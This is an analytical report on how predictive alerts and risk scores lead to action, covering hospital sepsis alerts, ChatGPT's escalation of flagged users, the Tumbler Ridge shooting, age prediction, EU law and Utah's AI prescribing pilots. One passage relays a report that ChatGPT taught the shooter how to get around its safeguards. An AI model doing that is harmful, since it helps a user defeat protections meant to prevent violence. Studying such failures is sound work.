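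Other studies give little reason to expect kidney alerts to save lives. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney damage was less likely to progress. Results seem to depend on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports better patient outcomes in seven of ten earlier nonrandomized studies, but less favorable results in the three earlier randomized trials.

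A more specific message may work better. The 2021 alert offered a menu of tests but didn't tell the clinician what to change for that patient. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts in more than 5,000 patients already taking a drug that could damage their kidneys further. Clinicians stopped more of the drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better, according to The Hospitalist (2022). The recommended action changed along with the message, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of delivery.

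### Alert fatigue and the Epic sepsis model

Clinicians who see too many useless alerts begin to dismiss all of them, including the important ones. This is called alert fatigue, and the best-known example involves sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2018 Epic, which sells medical records software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

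In 2021 Andrew Wong and others tested the Epic Sepsis Model on patients in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites studies elsewhere that found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

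If 12% of flagged patients are true cases, there are about eight flagged patients for every true case, but *Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts per true case. The numbers probably differ because the model rescored patients every 15 minutes, so one patient could set off many alerts. Counting patients rather than alerts can therefore make a system look far less tiring for staff than it is.

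The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But sepsis occurred in only about 3% of the visits, so most alerts would still be false. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

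The burden also depends on what the alert is for. If it only has to identify patients who will develop sepsis at some point in their stay, there are between four and eight alerts per case. Wong and colleagues suggest this may be good enough for adding a patient to a watch list. The same score could be too unreliable for calling a doctor to the bedside immediately.

Hospitals tolerate false alarms because delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But Wong and colleagues evaluated the forecasts and the Vanderbilt trial measured what clinicians did, so neither study shows that delivering a prediction in a better way improves patients' health.

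### How caseload and thresholds change a trial's result

Alert fatigue also makes trials harder to interpret. Researchers usually assume that a person's response to one case doesn't depend on the cases before it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, drop this assumption and propose three models of how people respond to a decision aid:

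- **Exposure:** people follow the tool more often when they see its advice in more of their cases.
- **Capacity:** they follow it less often when it flags more cases as high-risk.
- **Trust:** they follow it less often when they see it make more mistakes.

In the simplest capacity model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected is

b − a × (share of the judge's cases so far that came with a high-risk flag).

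Here b is the judge's starting willingness to follow the tool, and a is how quickly flags reduce it. (This b is not the benefit in the threshold rule.) The table uses a b of 60% and an a of 0.3, and shows how often the judge follows the tool once the share of flagged cases has settled.

| | Judge sees scores in half of cases | Judge sees scores in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags 20% of the people it scores | 57% | 54% |
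| Tool flags 60% of the people it scores | 51% | 42% |

Lowering the threshold makes the judge less responsive, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. A trial that shows scores in only half of the cases would also overstate the tool's influence after a full launch. In the exposure model, the same trial would understate that influence, because a judge who sees scores only occasionally may ignore them.

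Raji and Liu applied their models to data from Dane County, Wisconsin, where one judge had seen PSA scores only in even-numbered cases. When they lowered the threshold, so that the tool recommended detention more often, its measured effect on the simulated decisions shrank. They built the simulation on the assumption that judges tire of flags, so it doesn't test whether judges do. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, since some researchers have found that overloaded people rely on algorithms too much.

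They propose randomizing decision-makers as well as cases, so that some people always see the scores and others never do. The Vanderbilt trial didn't do this. Its 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each, so the 42% response rate was measured when pop-ups were rare. If the capacity model is right, the rate would fall once other departments added their own pop-ups.

### When the more accurate model finds fewer cases

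Even willing staff can run out of time. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies services that have a fixed number of places and can only encourage people to use them. It also accounts for people who ask for the service, or whom staff check, without an alert.

Capacity and compliance can change which model is better. In an invented example, ten of 100 patients will develop sepsis, and a nurse has time to check ten. Model A ranks five of the cases in its top ten and scatters the other five at random among the remaining 90. Model B ranks only three in its top ten, but the other seven are in its next 20.

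| | AUC | Cases found with 10 checks | Same, if the nurse acts on half of alerts | Cases found with 30 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.72 | 5 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| Model B | 0.88 | 3 | 3.3 | 10 |

(The figures are averages. In the third column, the hospital flags 20 patients so that the nurse still makes ten checks.)

Model B is much more accurate overall, but with ten checks and full compliance it finds two fewer cases. A hospital can't choose between the models by AUC alone, because the AUC counts performance at every threshold, including thresholds that would flag far more patients than the nurse can see. If the nurse ignores half of the alerts, the hospital has to go further down the list to fill the ten checks, and model B becomes the better choice.

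Chan and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation with records from eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A simulated physician assistant had 200 patients per shift and checked 60% of flagged patients and 10% of the others until time ran out. With time for only 10 to 30 checks, a model with an AUC of 0.806 found up to 22.8% more sepsis cases than the second version of Epic's model, which had an AUC of 0.826. The 60% and 10% were a clinician's estimates, and nobody tried the two models on real shifts, so the result shows that a reversal is plausible but not how common it is.

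The best threshold also depends on capacity. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, 100 people have risks spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a clinic has 20 appointments. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting an appointment without a prompt and a 60% chance with one. If the clinic prompts only the riskiest 10 people, it gets 15 requests on average, which leaves five appointments unused. If it prompts the riskiest 20, it fills all 20 appointments and sees 14 true cases on average.

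Prompting 30 people raises the count of true cases slightly, from 14 to 14.2, even though the clinic now has to turn five people away. This happens because the clinic gives out appointments at random among those who ask, so the extra high-risk requests crowd out some low-risk ones. Prompting 40 lowers the count back to 14. A gain of 0.2 hardly seems worth the harm of encouraging people to seek help and then refusing them, which the count leaves out.

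### Deciding when to interrupt

An interruption has a cost even when the alert is correct, because the clinician stops doing something else, often for another patient. The threshold rule can include this. Keep the rule's benefit b, harm c and probability p, and let k be the cost of one interruption. Let r₁ be the share of pop-ups that staff act on and r₀ the share of icons. A pop-up is better than an icon if

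(r₁ − r₀) × (p × b − (1 − p) × c) > k.

With b = 20 and c = 1, as in the earlier offer of help, and Vanderbilt's response rates of 42% and 4%, a pop-up is worthwhile above a risk of about 6% if the burden of an interruption, k, is 0.1 units. If k is a full unit, the risk has to exceed 17%. Neither the Vanderbilt trial nor the kidney trial measured k, so it is hard to say whether their alerts were worth the attention they took. The burden also isn't fixed, because each new alert makes staff a little more likely to ignore the next one.

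Pop-ups are easiest to justify when they are rare and urgent and recommend a specific action. Vanderbilt's were at least rare, and five or six of them were enough to produce one extra recorded assessment. The general kidney alert is much harder to defend because it reached a median of seven clinicians per patient, sometimes repeatedly, and did not improve the outcomes it was meant to improve.

A hospital can also avoid interrupting everyone by assigning one person to monitor the scores. At NewYork-Presbyterian, sepsis alerts go to a physician assistant who checks on patients, and the hospitals were considering a watch list based on a risk model. A list can work without pop-ups if somebody has time set aside to read it. Officers in Philadelphia, who heard the forecasts at roll call, had no such time.

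Defaults take even less attention, so they suit mild actions that are easy to undo, such as a text reminder, but they are riskier for severe ones. If an investigation or a jail term goes ahead unless somebody objects, a tired supervisor's inattention has the same effect as agreement, and even a legal duty of human review may add little protection. For these actions, the person in charge should have to decide before anything happens.

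## What AI companies do when a chatbot user is flagged

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, takes mild actions by default and leaves severe ones to human decision. When its software detects signs of danger in a conversation, the chatbot can answer more cautiously at once, but staff review the case before anyone reports it to police. Choosing an action is difficult because people can write the same words for very different reasons. Someone who asks how a school shooter got a gun may be planning an attack, writing a novel or doing homework.

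### From a changed answer to a police report

| Response | When it can happen | Harm to someone wrongly flagged | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious answer | Immediately | A less useful reply | Yes |
| Crisis line | Immediately | Slight annoyance | Yes, by ignoring it |
| Chat ended or account paused | Automatically | Lost work or a wait | Mostly |
| Restricted account | Automatically | Some topics and features blocked | Yes, with proof of age |
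| Human review | After a flag | An employee reads private messages | No |
| Ban | After review | Loss of the account | Yes, on appeal |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | After review | A secret revealed, perhaps to someone hostile | No |
| Report to police | After review, then police must act | A visit, a search or an arrest | No |

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company escalates a case. Automated tools flag an account, and trained staff review the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation, and any pattern in the user's behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria to assess the risk.

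How severe a response is depends largely on who else finds out about the flag. A pause or a ban involves only the company and the user, but telling a parent or the police can't be undone. The severe responses are also the slowest, which is a problem if an attack is imminent.

The mildest response to a flag, changing how the chatbot answers, seems to have improved. OpenAI tested giving ChatGPT short summaries of earlier warning signs, and reports that its measure of safe responses rose by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures measure the chatbot's answers, so they don't show whether fewer people came to harm.

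### Different rules for violence and self-harm

Under the policy OpenAI described in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), a small team would review the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban those users. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might tell the police. It would not report people who talked about harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. ChatGPT would direct them to a helpline instead, such as 988 in the United States.

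There is a good case for this distinction. The target of a threat may know nothing about it, so a call to police could be their only protection. A suicidal user is already in the conversation, so the chatbot can offer help directly. But some people who plan to kill others also plan to die, so a user can belong to both groups.

OpenAI has since added responses that fall between suggesting a helpline and contacting the police. In the fall of 2025 it began letting parents link their account to their teenager's. If its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, the parents may get an alert, though they can't read the conversations. In April 2026 the company said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Its wording on police also became firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" an imminent threat to them, and in its April 2026 policy it wrote "we notify law enforcement"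 of an imminent and credible risk to others. The later policy still mentions police only for harm to others.

Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if OpenAI shuts down a teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). On October 30, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, as Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't define the warning signs.

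Ending a chat is easy to do and to reverse, but it cuts off a conversation in which the chatbot might have calmed the person down or persuaded them to call someone. The company should measure how much harm this does.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before killing herself, DW reports.

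OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and that staff reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. They banned her, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a police report. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

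Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations, that some wanted to call the police, and that company leaders decided against it. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026, the government of British Columbia similarly alleges that the review team recommended a report to the RCMP and that the leadership refused. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, notes that no court has tested these claims.

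Whoever is right about the meeting, the detection system correctly picked out this account from those of hundreds of millions of users. The dispute is about what the company did next.

A ban was a poor response to the danger. It stops someone from using ChatGPT to plan violence, but it doesn't warn a possible victim or offer the user help. The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT, because she opened another account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but found the second account only after her name became public.

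O'Leary says OpenAI has since loosened its criteria with help from mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time before the company will consider a report. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised Canada a direct contact for police and better detection of returning users.

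O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, which she wrote 16 days after the attack. The looser criteria may already have been in force when the attack happened, but she doesn't mention re-examining accounts that the company had banned under the old ones. An organization that lowers its threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one, especially when there are few enough for people to review.

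OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but officers would have had to use the information to prevent an attack that was still eight months away. Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. People know about this account because of what its owner did, but not how many similar accounts belonged to users who never hurt anyone.

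The conversations would help settle whether the decision was reasonable, but OpenAI refused the province's request for them. Within days of the lawsuit, a *Mother Jones* reporter had published some of them. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the reporter learned that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. If so, a lower threshold for police reports would have fixed only part of the problem, because the mildest response, giving a safer answer, had also failed.

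### The dispute over reporting users to police

The threshold rule partly supports critics who want more reports. Suppose preventing a mass shooting does 1,000 times as much good as a needless police visit does harm. If a visit always prevented the attack, it would be justified when the risk of an attack was about 0.1%. If it worked one time in ten, the threshold would be about 1%. Both risks are far lower than most people would require before calling a threat credible and imminent.

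At a risk of 1%, however, 99 out of 100 visits would go to people who were not going to attack anyone. OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson. A visit can also go much worse than that, particularly if officers arrive expecting a gunman and find someone in a mental health crisis.

The calculation also leaves out people who never receive a visit. If users believe that mentioning a dark thought to a chatbot could bring the police, some will stop doing it, and the company will lose its chance to direct them to help. This worry is plausible because, by the estimate described earlier, residents of minority neighborhoods in Milwaukee made fewer emergency calls after officers there beat Frank Jude. Users who do intend violence might switch to a model running on their own computer, where no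 company could report them. This displacement would leave careless and innocent users more exposed to reports than determined ones.

A report to police also has to reach the right department. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether OpenAI would contact police where the user lives, which requires knowing the user's location, or police where the company is based.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to police between July and September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome, and no figure for an earlier quarter. As support, OpenAI linked to two news reports, the first about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The second, from a Kyrgyz site that cited the BBC, was about a farmer in Brazil whom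 police accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

If the accusation is true, the report may have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore detained in June, so the report came before the quarter that the case is supposed to illustrate. One contested case also can't establish how often such reports work.

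Other disclosures help put the 200 in proportion. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, which suggests that police usually learn of a dangerous conversation from the company rather than asking for it first. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation. Those reports typically include content that may itself be evidence of a crime, while a report about future violence relies on a judgment of what someone will do.

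A low threshold makes more sense for a careful investigation than for a police visit. Investigators can first look for a named target, a date or access to weapons, any of which would raise the estimated probability of violence. When the danger is serious but unclear, the company could also contact a crisis team that responds without police, if the city has one, to reduce the harm from a false alarm.

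OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has so far promised only "relevant data". To be useful, the reports would have to include how many accounts staff reviewed, how many they reported, and what police found.

### When a million people are flagged each week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). The estimate is more than a year old, and ChatGPT and its users have changed since.

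At this scale, even a five-minute review of each of these users would require OpenAI to have about 2,500 people working full-time. If it sent police to only 1% of them, officers would make 12,000 visits a week, compared with about 15 reports a week for violence in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the visits would be to people who were not about to attempt suicide, for the base-rate reasons explained earlier.

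A helpline number is easy to display and does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so ChatGPT can show it to everyone who might. But OpenAI admitted that the chatbot failed to direct people to such resources 9% of the time. If that rate applied to all 1.2 million, about 108,000 people a week would not be directed to help. Fixing this would be safer than searching for the few thousand who might warrant a police visit.

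Alerting a parent is a reasonable middle course for teenagers, but only if the alert arrives. In 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's alerts using more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and that no alerts arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about hurting herself. Other testers continued for 30 minutes or an hour.

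OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI could be partly right, since the test accounts were new and the system may rely on a longer history, but a teenager in crisis may also have a new account. An unreliable alert can be worse than none, because parents who expect a warning may watch less closely.

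### Age prediction and a way to correct it

OpenAI handles uncertainty about age very differently from uncertainty about violence. Its software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, the times of day they are active and the account's age. If the estimate is uncertain, the software places the user in the more restricted version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026, and *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says the placement is automatic.

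The restrictions cover content such as graphic violence and sexual or violent role-play. The account stays open, and nobody else learns of the guess. An adult can reverse the guess by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days and never passes them to OpenAI.

The predictions are often wrong. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying adults who were put in the teen version. OpenAI hasn't said how many there are. If the system misclassified 1% of 700 million adults, 7 million people would be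 affected.

OpenAI can protect more teenagers by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but it will then wrongly restrict more adults. That tradeoff is fair while the restrictions are mild and adults can easily remove them. It would be indefensible if the same guess about age led to a ban or a police report.

Some users, though, would rather cancel their subscription than send a picture of their face to verify their age, so the restriction is effectively permanent for them. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. But its current help page says that whether users can verify depends on their account, and that a fault in the mobile app shows the option to some people who can't use it. Adults can still verify at any time if an updated prediction has moved them into the teen version.

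The consequences of guessing a user's age are also growing. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even if they had shown no sign of violent intent. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers will lose access to that information too. Each time the company bases another restriction on the prediction, it should check whether the error rate is still acceptable.

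## Rules that limit what a prediction may trigger

OpenAI decides for itself which restrictions an age prediction can trigger, and it can add another next month. A law, contract or published policy is harder to change, and it can fix the allowed actions before anyone has a score and a reason to use it for something else. Lawmakers and agencies have tried five kinds of limit.

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
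|---|---|---|
| Ban on a use | EU ban on some predictions that a person will offend | Similar uses just outside the definition stay legal |
| Required human decision | EU right not to face a fully automated decision | The human may approve everything |
| Purpose limit on data | Allegheny County's promise to keep its Hello Baby scores out of investigations | Later officials may want the data |
| Short list of actions | Utah's list of acne treatments | The list can grow |
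| Permission that widens in stages | Utah's three stages of physician review | The next stage may begin without good evidence |

US state legislatures and police departments are still developing rules for police use of AI, according to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026). The European Union already has some.

### The EU ban on predicting who will offend

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Article 5(1)(d), which has applied since February 2025, bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on personality traits or on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from personal data. The Act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence and lists facts that should never be enough by themselves for such a prediction, including a person's birthplace,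 debts, number of children and type of car.

The word "solely" makes the rule much narrower. The article exempts software that helps a human assess someone's part in a crime, if the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts. Police who have a witness can therefore use software to help evaluate a suspect. It is less clear whether the article allows a tool that adds a few past convictions to a profile, because it doesn't define how much weight the other facts must carry.

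The ban mostly doesn't cover forecasts about places. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices explain that such forecasts don't assess an individual. A map like the one in the Philadelphia experiment would therefore normally be legal, but it could become illegal if police used it to give risk scores to the people who live there. This distinction makes sense for a rule about profiling, but it doesn't protect people whom officers stop on a marked block.

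Predicting who will become a victim of crime is also legal, but the Act treats it as a "high-risk" use, so developers and users have extra duties, such as keeping logs and making sure a person can override the system. Chicago's first list of likely murder victims would probably fall into this category, yet police used it to look for suspects. A rule about what a model may predict can't prevent that, so the law also has to restrict what officers do with the prediction.

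The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as policing and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A police tool that falls just outside the ban can therefore operate until December 2027 without the safeguards lawmakers designed for it, although data protection law still applies.

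### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. All three exceptions require safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. A separate 2016 directive sets a similar rule for police.

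An organization could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The EU's top court considered a version of this problem in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency gave only a general outline and argued that lenders made the decisions.

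The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were worried that the applicant could otherwise get an explanation from neither the lender nor SCHUFA, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would deny having decided anything.

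The ruling matters well beyond credit, because many organizations buy scores from a company that has no part in the final decision. But the court didn't define how much reliance on a score is too much. Measuring how often staff depart from the score can be misleading. If a lender's employees agree with 98% of scores, they may be accepting every score without checking it, or the scores may be good. A better test would be to include some deliberately wrong scores in employees' work and count how many they catch. Allegheny County's hotline staff would probably have passed such a test, since their departures from the screening tool more than halved a racial gap in its recommendations.

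In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed another change, which might weaken Article 22. The new wording would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. Regulators had more narrowly interpreted the exception's requirement that the automated decision be "necessary". The change would give companies a clearer rule, but it would also remove much of the pressure to involve a person before refusing somebody a loan.

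### Acne prescriptions without a doctor

Utah permits a short list of actions and widens that permission in stages. On October 5, 2026, the startup Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients upload photos of their face and answer health questions. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

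ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes software that can prescribe only from a list of preapproved treatments. For now these are all applied to the skin, and the system doesn't cover severe acne. A clinician takes over if a patient needs pills or isn't improving. The list limits the harm from a bad prediction without requiring a better model, because the software can't prescribe anything more harmful than the treatments on it.

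Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state relaxes its rules only for services described in Nolla's proposal, and every party must sign any change to the proposal. The contract also bars Nolla from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

Utah had already tried a similar arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. That pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes of dose. The 192 drugs include blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, but a patient who runs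 out of them may have a stroke, so refusing a renewal can be as dangerous as granting one.

| Physician's role | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it is issued | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterward | About the next 400 or 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Reviews a sample | Weekly | 5–10% each month |

(Accounts of the acne pilot differ on whether its second stage ends with the 500th patient or covers another 500.)

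### What evidence would justify each stage

Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the state should know how often they would have chosen differently from the software. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. That is encouraging, but a doctor who sees the software's choice first may accept it out of habit, so the physicians should choose before they see the recommendation. The cases in which they disagree should also be reviewed, because prescribing a slightly weak cream is much less serious than mistaking another disease for acne.

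A hundred patients is too few to rule out rare harm. If none of them suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, saying the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those cases could provide much of the missing evidence if independent doctors checked them. The state should also test the software on people it should turn away, such as those with severe acne or a suspicious mole.

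The second stage is reasonable for acne even with some remaining doubt, because physicians review the prescriptions daily and a patient who uses the wrong cream for a day will rarely suffer lasting damage. Relying on daily review would be reckless for a drug that can kill with the first dose. Whether later review can adequately replace prior approval depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can reverse it.

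Moving to weekly samples requires evidence about patients' outcomes as well as their prescriptions. Nolla checks in with patients every week, so it can count how many improve, how many have side effects and how many turn out to have had a different condition from the one diagnosed. Even if none of 500 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 0.6%.

Samples are also slow to reveal a new problem. Suppose the software writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20 of them, and an update introduces a mistake that affects 1% of patients. Each week, the sample has less than a one in five chance of including an affected patient. Even if the physician recognized the mistake at first sight, it would on average go unnoticed for more than five weeks and affect about 11 patients. The company should return to checking every prescription after any significant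 update.

The renewal agreement names several benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing score for any of them. Its stages advance with the number of patients, as do those of the acne pilot, according to published descriptions. A patient count shows how much experience the company has, but not whether the results were good. Utah should write down in advance which results would allow the next stage and which would send the company back to the previous one. As a blunt remedy, the state can end the renewal agreement at any time.

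It also matters who does the checking, because Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, works for Nolla. The agreement lets state-vetted auditors receive anonymized data, and Utah would be wise to use them before each change of stage.

The list of treatments may also grow. Fadul hopes to include patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. KSL reports that the company is also exploring birth control. Some birth control pills raise the risk of blood clots, so a good record with acne creams would provide very little evidence about whether AI should prescribe them. Each addition needs its own evidence and probably its own first stage.

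State permission may not be enough either. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review.

### A traffic stop in Montana

Limits on what a prediction may trigger are much weaker when the people who act on it don't have to mention it. In 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the US Border Patrol has units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, which study Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police. The police then pull over drivers who are not suspected of any specific crime.

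One case came to light because the driver received a government document while defending himself in court. According to 404 Media's account, quoted by Techdirt, a Border Patrol agent in the Spokane Sector had looked through law enforcement databases and found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The agent's unit passed information to local authorities in Montana, who stopped the driver for an obstructed license plate and charged him with driving under the influence.

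Police had two reasons for the stop, the plate and the financial pattern, but only the plate had to justify it legally. Since *Whren v. United States* (1996), American police can stop a driver for a real traffic violation whatever their actual motive. Nobody had to show that the financial pattern was good evidence of drug trafficking, because it wasn't the official ground for the stop. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* explains that the officer could give the plate as the reason while the financial analysis stayed hidden. Lawyers call this parallel construction, which means finding a second basis for an investigation so that the original one doesn't have to be disclosed in court.

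A stop can then lead to a search. In discussing a related Border Patrol program that uses license plate readers, the ACLU of Maine, a civil liberties group, says that police need the driver's permission or probable cause to search a car, but that intimidated drivers often give permission. Officers may also bring a drug-sniffing dog, whose reaction can give them probable cause.

The agent's phrase, "commonly associated with", would not justify much even if a judge examined it. Suppose that one in 1,000 drivers is carrying drugs, and that a financial pattern appears in half of those drivers and in 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 drivers, the pattern would flag 50 who have drugs and 999 who don't. So 95% of the flagged drivers would have no drugs, even though the pattern is associated with trafficking. The actual figures may be better or worse, but neither the public nor the officer at the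 roadside can check them.

Nobody outside the program knows how many stops found nothing. The people most likely to learn about the prediction are those charged with something, because drivers who are let go have no court case and never receive the document that would tell them why an officer was following them. The drunk-driving charge in Montana doesn't confirm the forecast, which was about drugs.

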